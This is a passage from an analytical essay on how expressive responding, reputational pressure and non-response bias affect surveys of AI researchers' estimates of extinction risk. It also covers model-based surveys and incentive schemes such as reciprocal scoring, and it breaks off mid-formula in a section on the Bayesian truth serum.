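In some later experiments, people gave answers they could hardly have believed. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), showed people unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Trump voters chose Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

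Other studies found much less pretence. *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (Adam Berinsky, 2018) found little evidence that people endorse political rumors just to make a point. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) paid respondents for correct answers and found that most of the partisan gap remained, which they attributed to biased reasoning. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair concluded that most Republicans who say the 2020 election was stolen seem to mean it.

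The insincere share of a disagreement therefore ranges from almost none to more than half, depending on the subject. It seems to be largest for facts that people rarely think about, such as the size of the federal debt, and smallest for beliefs that are central to how they see the world. It is probably small, then, for an AI researcher who has argued in public for years that the danger is real, or that it is nonsense, and larger for someone who has barely considered the question.

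### Named and anonymous forecasters

Professional economic forecasters have reputations to protect, and their forecasts of growth and inflation can be checked within a year or so. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, models forecasters whose employers value publicity as well as accuracy. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else gets no attention for being right, so forecasters can benefit from departing from the consensus. In twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth, the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, as the model predicts.

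Concern for reputation can also push forecasts toward the consensus. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs after a bold forecast that turned out badly, and that they also stayed closer to the consensus. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont found a similar pattern among economists in a Business Week survey that printed each forecaster's name. As they became older and better established, their predictions became more extreme and less accurate.

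If reputation causes this pattern, it should disappear when forecasts are anonymous. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia checked this in 1997 with the bank's survey of professional forecasters, which publishes individual answers without names, and did not find Lamont's pattern. Different people may answer the two surveys, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, but it is the closest economics has to a test of named against anonymous forecasts.

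ESPAI resembles the anonymous survey, because Grace and colleagues told invitees that they would anonymize the results. The estimates that made news in September 2026 resemble the Business Week forecasts, because they came with names and employers. If the economists' evidence holds for AI risk, which nobody has checked, a famous scientist's named estimate is likely to be further from the consensus than their private view, and a junior researcher's is likely to be closer to it.

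### Two camps among AI experts

Identity could shape answers about AI only if researchers fall into recognizable camps, and Field (2025) concluded in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that they do. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a research fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities, and Field looked at which answers went together.

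Answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and they want powerful AI sooner. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thinks technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

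The figure for safety researchers is less reliable than it looks, because it almost certainly comes from only seven people. All nine of their averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for example). The difference between academics and industry is based on more people, but it is small.

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the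 others. Field concludes that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That may be true, but here too people may have been worried before they did the reading, and knowing the vocabulary is partly a sign of belonging to the safety community. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" statement was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field's own experiment also gives little support to the unfamiliarity explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and their opinions barely changed. But five minutes of reading does little to remedy unfamiliarity, so this doesn't refute Field either.

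A larger survey found much less distinct camps. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with about thirty controversial statements and looked for the patterns that best summarized the answers. The strongest pattern, which separated enthusiasts for ever larger models from doubters, explained 11.7% of the variation, and eight patterns together explained 41%. Michael and colleagues concluded that their respondents couldn't be sorted cleanly into a few opposing camps. Field's two clusters may be sharper partly because nearly all of Field's nine statements were about one dispute, and because the sample included people recruited from one side of it.

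Even a perfect split into camps wouldn't show that anyone was insincere. The beliefs in Field's clusters support one another. Someone who thinks that future AI systems will have no goals and an off switch that always works ought to think the risk is overstated. People also choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe, so safety researchers would be more worried than other people even if everyone reported their exact beliefs. Colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other, so they share sincere errors as well as insights. To show that a camp's answers are partly for display, an experimenter has to change the reward for honesty and find that the answers change, as Prior and colleagues did.

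### Guessing what colleagues believe

People who try to stay close to their colleagues' views may be wrong about what those views are. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict, for each statement, what share of NLP researchers would agree. The predictions were often far off. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They expected 53% to want more insights from neighboring sciences, but 82% did. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made slightly larger errors than the rest.

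Some of this probably comes from unsure people choosing the middle of the five ranges offered, 40% to 60%. On whether artificial general intelligence should concern the field, the actual split was close to even, at 58%, and the predictions were about right.

If researchers shade their answers to risk surveys towards what they think their colleagues believe, misjudgments like these can push the results towards a view that few of them hold. But the same figures suggest that this didn't happen much in an anonymous questionnaire. Respondents thought about half their colleagues believed in scaling, yet 83% of those who took a side rejected it. Had they mainly wanted to match their peers, their answers would have been closer to an even split.

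In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said "nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have accepted something milder. Others objected that people, not AI systems, make decisions. That objection has little to do with how likely a disaster is, so a respondent could mark "disagree" just to reject a way of talking about AI. Michael and colleagues regard the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Agreement didn't necessarily mean pessimism either, since 23% of respondents both found such a catastrophe plausible and expected the field to do more good than harm.

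In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues came closer to asking researchers about the other camp. They asked 671 respondents to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. "Almost entirely" was the answer of 11% and "to a large extent" of 44%, a total of 55%, compared with 59% in 2022.

Grace and colleagues think that respondents had the general public in mind rather than worried researchers, and the wording supports them. "Future risks" also covers far more than extinction. In the same survey, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 people were typical, at least 13% of them both gave it that chance and attributed most concern to misunderstanding. Some of these people may sincerely think that the public fears the wrong things. Others may want to report a worrying number while making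 clear that they aren't alarmists.

### A survey among peers

The most direct account of peer pressure in a risk survey comes from a participant in one that a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent to people working on AI safety and long-term strategy in August 2020. The participant later described feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, and worrying that a high number would make them or their community look weird. They gave their real estimate anyway, partly because they believed the survey was anonymous. Their guess about colleagues was good, since the 75 respondents' median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10% (the mean was 23%).

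The same person recalled twice giving unusually low estimates for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who would probably be put off by high numbers, and realizing it only afterwards. This falls between the categories in the table, because the speaker changed the number for an audience without deciding to. The evidence is only one person's recollection, and that person resisted the pressure in the survey itself.

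If many people did the same, named public estimates should be lower than anonymous ones, and some evidence fits this. In 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, ran an anonymous survey of 44 people at AI safety organizations and leading labs. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. This was among the highest figures when compared with about fifteen earlier estimates, most of them public and named. But three other anonymous surveys had given notably lower figures, including the one with the uneasy participant, even though its question covered more kinds of AI disaster.

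Several things besides honesty could explain why the MIRI employee's survey came out so much higher:

- The 2020 survey offered a list of answers with fourteen choices below 10% and two above 90%, which suggests that low answers are normal. The later one asked for a number.
- Among respondents who named an employer, about one in five worked at MIRI in the later survey, against one in 43 in the earlier one. MIRI's own staff had a median of 70%. Without them and those who named no employer, the median was still 26%.
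- Respondents knew that the person asking expected a disaster, and may have wanted to agree or at least not to seem naive.

Giving an estimate close to one's peers' can also be sensible. A researcher who privately arrives at 65% and learns that dozens of informed colleagues say 10% has good reason to lower the estimate. An answer of 20% would then be sincere, even if the researcher would say 65% when asked to ignore other people's views. A reader of the 2021 results suggested that surveys ask for both the independent estimate and the adjusted one. This would roughly separate respondents who were persuaded by their colleagues from those who were afraid of them, though a frightened respondent might lower both estimates.

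### Motives in both directions

Critics and defenders of the surveys tend to name only the motives that would distort the other side's answers. Staff at AI companies, for example, have reason to play down the danger, because a high estimate invites regulation and makes it awkward to explain why they stay. Choosing to build the technology may also bias their reasoning, so that they sincerely believe a low estimate. But a high estimate makes the product sound powerful and supports the argument that a careful company must develop the technology first.

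Safety researchers' work matters only if the danger is real, and their funding and friendships may depend on others believing it is. They also have reasons to understate the danger. Forecasters sound like sober scientists if they say the risk is small but worth attention, and like cranks if they call it likely. Some fear that alarm would make countries race to build AI or push governments into bad laws, or that they will be accused of causing a panic.

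Critics of the extinction debate also have a stake in the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who answered ESPAI and regretted it, as saying that vague talk of extinction serves as "a smokescreen" for urgent current problems. Anyone who thinks so has a reason to answer 0%, whatever they privately believe. A critic of the AI companies could also give a high number to discredit them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to answer the questions, objecting that they were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster.

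Other critics in the article pointed to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, and AI Impacts has had support from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. A funder's opinion can affect the results by influencing which questions are asked, or because respondents guess what the organizers hope to hear. The vague invitation reduces this guessing before people start the survey, but not after they have read the questions.

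Anonymous respondents, unlike famous scientists, have little reason to distort their answers to gain influence, because one answer barely changes the result. A person who believes 5% but writes 100% on version 1 of ESPAI's direct question raises the mean of its 1,321 answers by 0.07 percentage points. A coordinated group could have more effect, since moving a few dozen answers from 5% to 10% would have doubled the median. There is no sign that anyone organized this, and the vague invitation would have made it difficult.

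Exaggeration on both sides doesn't necessarily cancel out. Suppose half of a sample believes 4% but writes 0% to show disdain, while the other half believes 10% but writes 20% to show concern. The mean rises from 7% to 10%, because the skeptics can lower their answers by only four points, while the worried have much more room to raise theirs. Expressive responding would therefore tend to raise the mean of an extinction survey, even if the two camps were equally large and equally prone to it. The median would move much less unless people near the middle also exaggerated.

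### Experiments that surveys of AI risk still lack

No survey of AI researchers seems to have varied the conditions as political scientists do, although ESPAI could add most of these experiments cheaply.

The simplest test would copy the appeal for accurate answers that Prior and colleagues used. It cost nothing, worked about as well as paying $2 per answer, and, unlike payment, can be used with questions that will never be scored. A survey could show the appeal to a random half of researchers before they answer. If the gap between worried and unworried researchers were smaller in that half, part of the gap would come from researchers signalling a position or answering hastily. The appeal might work less well here, because Prior and colleagues also told participants that the questions had right and wrong answers and that they would see their results at the end.

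A test of whether reputation affects answers would ask people to agree to be either named or anonymous, then tell a random half that their answers will appear under their names. Without that prior consent, more cautious people would drop out of the named group. If named answers cluster more tightly than anonymous ones, researchers are staying close to their peers' views. Lamont's results suggest analyzing junior and senior researchers separately, since being named could shift their answers in opposite directions, and the shifts could cancel out in the average.

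A list experiment hides individual answers even from the organizers. For example, one random group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same four plus "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.2, then about 40% of people hold the sensitive view. Comparing this with the share who say so directly would show how many people hide it or feign it. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes around 1,600 people per group. Testing a single statement would therefore take around 3,200 people, more than ESPAI's whole 2023 sample. The method also doesn't stop people from trying to influence the average, because they can misreport a count as easily as a percentage.

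Organizers could also reuse the accuracy bonus from the test of effort on nearer-term questions that divide the camps, such as whether a specified kind of AI accident will happen within a year. They would pay a random half of the respondents for accuracy and the other half a flat fee. LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, but it offers the reward to its whole panel, so it has no comparison group. If the bonus left the gap between the camps unchanged, their disagreement on these questions would be mostly sincere, and their disagreement about extinction would be somewhat more likely to be sincere too. This would be weak evidence about extinction, however, because someone who answers honestly about next year's accidents for money can still use the extinction question to make a point.

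## Who chooses to answer

In 2023, ESPAI's invitations reached 18,459 AI researchers, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. If those who did not reply hold different opinions, the results contain non-response bias. Appeals for accuracy and promises of anonymity cannot correct this bias, because they can only change the answers of people who fill in the questionnaire.

### How different the silent 85% would have to be

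About a quarter of the people who answered version 1 of ESPAI's direct question wrote 1% or less, and the median was 5%. For the median of everyone invited to be 1%, half of them would have to think the risk is that low. With 1,000 invitations and 150 replies, the numbers would be:

| | Would say 1% or less | Would say more than 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 38 | 112 | 150 |
| Stayed silent | 462 | 388 | 850 |
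| Everyone invited | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

For half of all the researchers surveyed to put the risk at 1% or less, 54% of those who didn't reply would have to hold that view, compared with 25% of those who did. Researchers with estimates that low would then have replied about a third as often as everyone else (about 7.5% of the time versus 22.5%).

A low response rate doesn't show that people with higher estimates were more likely to reply, but it leaves room for that possibility. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post presenting the results, pointed out that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%. If the groups with higher and lower estimates were the same size, a 60% response rate would allow a threefold difference only if 90% of the first group and 30% of the second replied.

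Paul Christiano replied to the commenter that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer the survey, the share of all researchers who gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance would be only about 20%, compared with roughly 40% of respondents. He thought a threefold effect implausibly large for a survey presented as being about AI progress. The biggest differences in response rates between groups, such as academia and industry, were around 1.5 to 1, and an effect of that size would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

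A selection effect of 1.5 could still change the headline figure. On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If they were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median is below 5%. The bias could also run the other way. On version 1, 47% answered 10% or more, and if those respondents were only 11% less likely to reply than the rest, the true median is 10%. Selection of the size Christiano expected could lower the median to slightly below 5% or raise it to 10%, but probably couldn't lower it to 1%.

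### What ESPAI did about it

The invitation was vague so that people wouldn't decide whether to respond based on their opinions about risk. But the emails named some of the organizers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which could have revealed the topic. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, but says this was not a careful experiment because other parts of the invitation changed too.

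Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so most probably left for reasons unrelated to it. Even if all 492 would have given the extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would have lowered the median only to just under 5%.

Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% quit and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This argument is weaker for Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

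The organizers also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were clearly less likely to reply:

| Group | Presence among respondents (100% = no difference) | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% | Median of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
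| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% overall |
| People who studied in Asia as undergraduates | 84% | Median of 10% on the direct questions, against 5% for North America and Europe |

Correcting for these differences would change the results little. Women are about one in ten of the authors invited, so even if the share answering 5% or more were 20 points lower among women than men, weighting women in proportion would lower the overall share by less than one point. Correcting for the shortage of respondents who studied in Asia would raise the risk estimate.

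Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She told Scientific American that the survey probably attracted junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". The table supports her guess, since senior authors did reply less often, but respondents with many citations gave similar answers to everyone else. Length of experience made more difference. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 54% among people with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. The median for the most experienced group was therefore below 5%, although Grace and colleagues describe the effect of seniority as small.

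A check like this can only detect bias connected to publicly available facts, and a worried professor and a dismissive one may have the same employer, gender and number of citations. The 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject doesn't rule out bias either, because dismissive researchers could still have been less likely to answer.

### People who refuse on principle

At least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, declined to answer because of the survey's content. The vague invitation did not affect his decision because he read the questions first.

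Researchers usually check how much such refusals matter by going back to the people who didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, wrote personally to 28 non-respondents to their survey about when human-level AI would arrive. One researcher had already told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The personal emails brought in three more answers, none of which suggested that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. Three answers are too few to show much, and they were about when human-level AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be.

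In 2024 Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and wanted to prevent this. Grace takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, but thinks the true share is probably lower and that even 10% would have a small effect.

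The arithmetic supports her on 10%. Suppose that a tenth of the nonrespondents refused on principle and would all have given the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and that the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. But the median would drop below 5% if about 16% had refused on principle, which is slightly less than the two in twelve (17%) among the replies. With only 12 replies, the true share who refused on principle could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and the people who explained themselves may not be typical.

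Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's remaining limitations, though she finds it implausible that the bias substantially affects the results. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. The forum commenter had proposed something similar, offering $100 to a random sample of 4,000 people. At a 30% response rate this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 ESPAI would have paid if every respondent had taken the $50. Grace replied that the team had already tried $100 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

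The 2023 pilot of the $50 payment could provide a cheaper test, because the extra respondents in the paid group would not have answered without it. If the paid and unpaid groups gave similar answers before the organizers extended the offer to everyone, that would be evidence that reluctant researchers think like willing ones. Another check would be to compare people who answered the first email with those who needed several reminders, and the anonymized answers are public.

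### A larger survey with fewer replies

Some critics of ESPAI prefer a survey by researchers at University College London, which asked about worries and values instead of probabilities. Its results first appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticized ESPAI for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and for asking them to put a probability on extinction.

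O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than ESPAI, about 5% compared with 14%, counting finished questionnaires in both surveys. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 remained after the team removed those who hadn't ticked "yes" on the consent form. Grace gives the response rate as 4%, counting only the answers analyzed, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, counting everyone who started. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

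In one survey, only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The most common answers were malicious use, at 11%, and misuse, at 10%. In ESPAI, by contrast, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the different questions rather than from who answered. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. ESPAI's own respondents did much the same. 86% of them said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

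### Groups chosen for their interest

Other surveys have asked similar questions of groups that clearly differ from AI authors. None of the questions matches ESPAI's exactly, although one uses the same wording.

| Group | Median | Difference from ESPAI's version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | 5% | None |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | Covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, only before 2100 |
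| 89 people at a Harvard event, March 2026 | 40–60% band | Adds the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention"; seven bands instead of a free answer |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | 10% | Same words, but asks for a number from 0 to 1, a 90% interval, the likeliest cause and an explanation |

The 59 leaders answered before an invitation-only summit on existential risk and agreed to make their answers public. Their mean estimate was 34%, and half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors. The question counted every cause, which should raise the estimates, but stopped at 2100, which should lower them. One respondent attributed most of their probability to events such as nuclear war following the collapse of civilization.

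People reach such a summit by spending years on the problem, and few do that if they think it isn't real. One attendee also objected that the invitations favored people with similar views, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The survey helps show what this community believes, but a newspaper would mislead readers by calling the 25% figure the view of "AI experts".

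The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Only eight of them were faculty or academic researchers, and 13 were retired. After the talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% band.

The organizers of that event also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", the same wording that earlier polls had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 70% of 1,001 US voters in 2023. Among the 89 people at the event, 93% agreed before the talk started. Some of the gap may be due to time, but two years can hardly explain a 53-point difference between two groups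 in the same university town.

### What the language models add

Non-response is rare when the respondents are language models instead of human experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports valid answers to 3,220 of 3,330 queries. This makes models convenient for studying the effects of wording, because an experimenter can ask the same model a question in a hundred ways without it getting tired or dropping out.

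The models' estimates were about the same with no reasoning and with the maximum amount, although more reasoning raised the upper end of the interval. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The paper treats price as a rough stand-in for capability, but the pattern could reflect either better judgment or different training.

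The models' answers can't show what researchers would say if answering took no effort and they had no career worries. Models learn from text written by people with those same motives, and developers with a stake in the subject then train them further in how to answer. People who write about AI and extinction also mostly find the subject important, so models inherit the selection bias that survey organizers try to remove. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

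The middle 90% of the 241 models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI authors. Systems trained on much of the same text would be expected to agree this closely, so they do not amount to 241 separate opinions. Their agreement also hides the disagreement among the people who wrote that text.

### How much depends on the choice of population

ESPAI's choice of conferences seems to have little effect on its results. When the organizers expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, researchers from the added venues gave answers similar to those from the original two. Mitchell objected that the list still left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there might well give different answers, but it would take many of them to move a median based on thousands of people.

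Surveying a different kind of expert changes the estimates much more. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', although both groups answered the same question. The fivefold difference between the authors surveyed in ESPAI and the 59 leaders probably also comes mostly from who the respondents were, since even the least worried leader's estimate matched the median author's. It is harder to tell how much of the tenfold difference for the Harvard audience comes from who answered, because the bands and the added assumption may account for a good part of it.

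Non-response within a single population is probably a smaller problem than the choice of whom to invite. A realistic amount of it could move ESPAI's median to a little under 5% or up to 10%, about as much as the change from version 1 to version 2 did. The criticism that surveys exaggerate the risk through selection is therefore strong for the summit and the Harvard event. It is weak for ESPAI, unless researchers who think the risk is negligible are far less willing to answer than anyone has shown. Even if everyone invited had answered, most of the spread between surveys would remain, because the organizers invited different groups.

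## Paying forecasters to predict one another

Organizers will never have a usable outcome for scoring forecasts of extinction by 2100, but they can compare each person's forecast with other people's as soon as everyone has answered. In intersubjective scoring, they pay forecasters to predict what other forecasters say. The economist John Maynard Keynes described such a game in 1936, in which newspaper readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice.

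Players in Keynes's beauty contest have no reason to care which faces are prettiest. Economists have since tried to design versions of the game in which a player's best guess about the other players' answers is also their best guess about the truth.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method that the XPT later used. It works like this:

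1. The organizer recruits people who have forecast accurately in the past.
2. The organizer divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
3. Everyone submits a forecast, knowing that the payment shrinks with the squared distance between that forecast and the other group's median.
4. The organizer calculates the medians and pays within days.

A forecaster in one group can't see the other group's answers, but knows that its members are careful and have access to much the same evidence. The forecaster's best guess about their median is therefore whatever the evidence seems to show. Members of the other group reason the same way about the first. If everyone does this, nobody can earn more by reporting something else, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium.

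In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care somewhat about being right and also want the prize. Let a be the weight a forecaster puts on being close to the truth, and w the weight on being close to the others. The best report is

(a × own estimate + w × expected answer of the others) / (a + w)

The model assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so someone whose own estimate is 5% expects the others to average 5% too. The formula then gives 5% whatever the weights, and a bigger prize only gives forecasters more reason to do research. The result changes if a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. A researcher whose own estimate is 1% and who expects a median of 5% does best to report 3% if the two weights are equal, and 4.6% if the prize has nine times the weight of accuracy.

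Honest effort is also only one of several equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three answers match. If each expects the others to choose a particular number, none of them gains by choosing a different one. To rule out the two answers that take less effort, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know it. This is why the researchers want forecasters with a track record to protect.

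Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues reply that big groups miss little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This argument is convincing for articles, but not for an unpublished experiment that only a few employees of an AI company know about.

### Two experiments

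In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people on Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes, and had 17 superforecasters answer the same questions. The table gives the typical error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

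| Group | People | How to win a prize | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Be closest to what happened | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be closest to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Be closest to what happened | −0.87 |

Forecasters paid by reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those paid by their Brier scores on the actual outcomes (p = 0.40) and more accurate than the control group, which had no incentive (p = 0.001). Reciprocal scoring closed about a third of the gap between the control group and the superforecasters. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the Brier group was slightly more accurate than the reciprocal scoring group (p = 0.03).

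The payment may not explain all of the gain, or any of it, because the two groups also got different instructions. Karger and colleagues told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be accurate. They told the control group to answer as if chatting with friends. Prior and colleagues had found that merely asking people for accuracy can work as well as paying them for it.

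Lehmann's (2024) review of more than 25 such methods, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that this wasn't really reciprocal scoring, because participants were trying to match a panel they had reason to think was better than they were. Aiming at the truth was therefore an obvious strategy, and predicting a group of equals might not have the same effect.

The other experiment did use two comparable groups. In August 2020, 22 forecasters with excellent records, split into two teams, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams had no contact with each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020).

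But the forecasters were too optimistic about the death toll itself. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would have paid well for those forecasts, because it rewarded the teams for agreeing.

Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, while seven said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their belief, by about 15% on average. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. A third or so is a lot to admit misreporting, given that these were skilled people who had agreed to help test the method.

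### How the XPT used it

The XPT's organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Their recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes a procedure that differs from the 2021 experiments. Participants gave their own forecast of each long-run event and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Only their predictions of others' answers counted towards the reciprocal score, so someone who privately put extinction at 20% could give that as their own forecast and predict 1% for the superforecasters without being penalised.

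Scoring participants on how well they predict one another's forecasts lets people with unusual views report them openly. It also doesn't directly reward an honest or careful answer to the question the public cares about. FRI calls the long-run forecasts incentivized, but the incentive affects participants' own estimates only if predicting others helps improve them.

As with extinction from all causes, the participants who predicted the others best were less worried about AI. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth gave 0.24%, against 3% for the whole group. If predicting others well is a sign of good judgment, the tournament's headline figures are about four times too high for superforecasters and twelve times too high for AI experts.

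The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The best-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

### The Bayesian truth serum

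Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) also asks for both an opinion and a prediction, but it pays for both. Respondents choose an answer and estimate what share of people will choose each one. The opinion earns

ln(share who gave this answer / share that people predicted for it)

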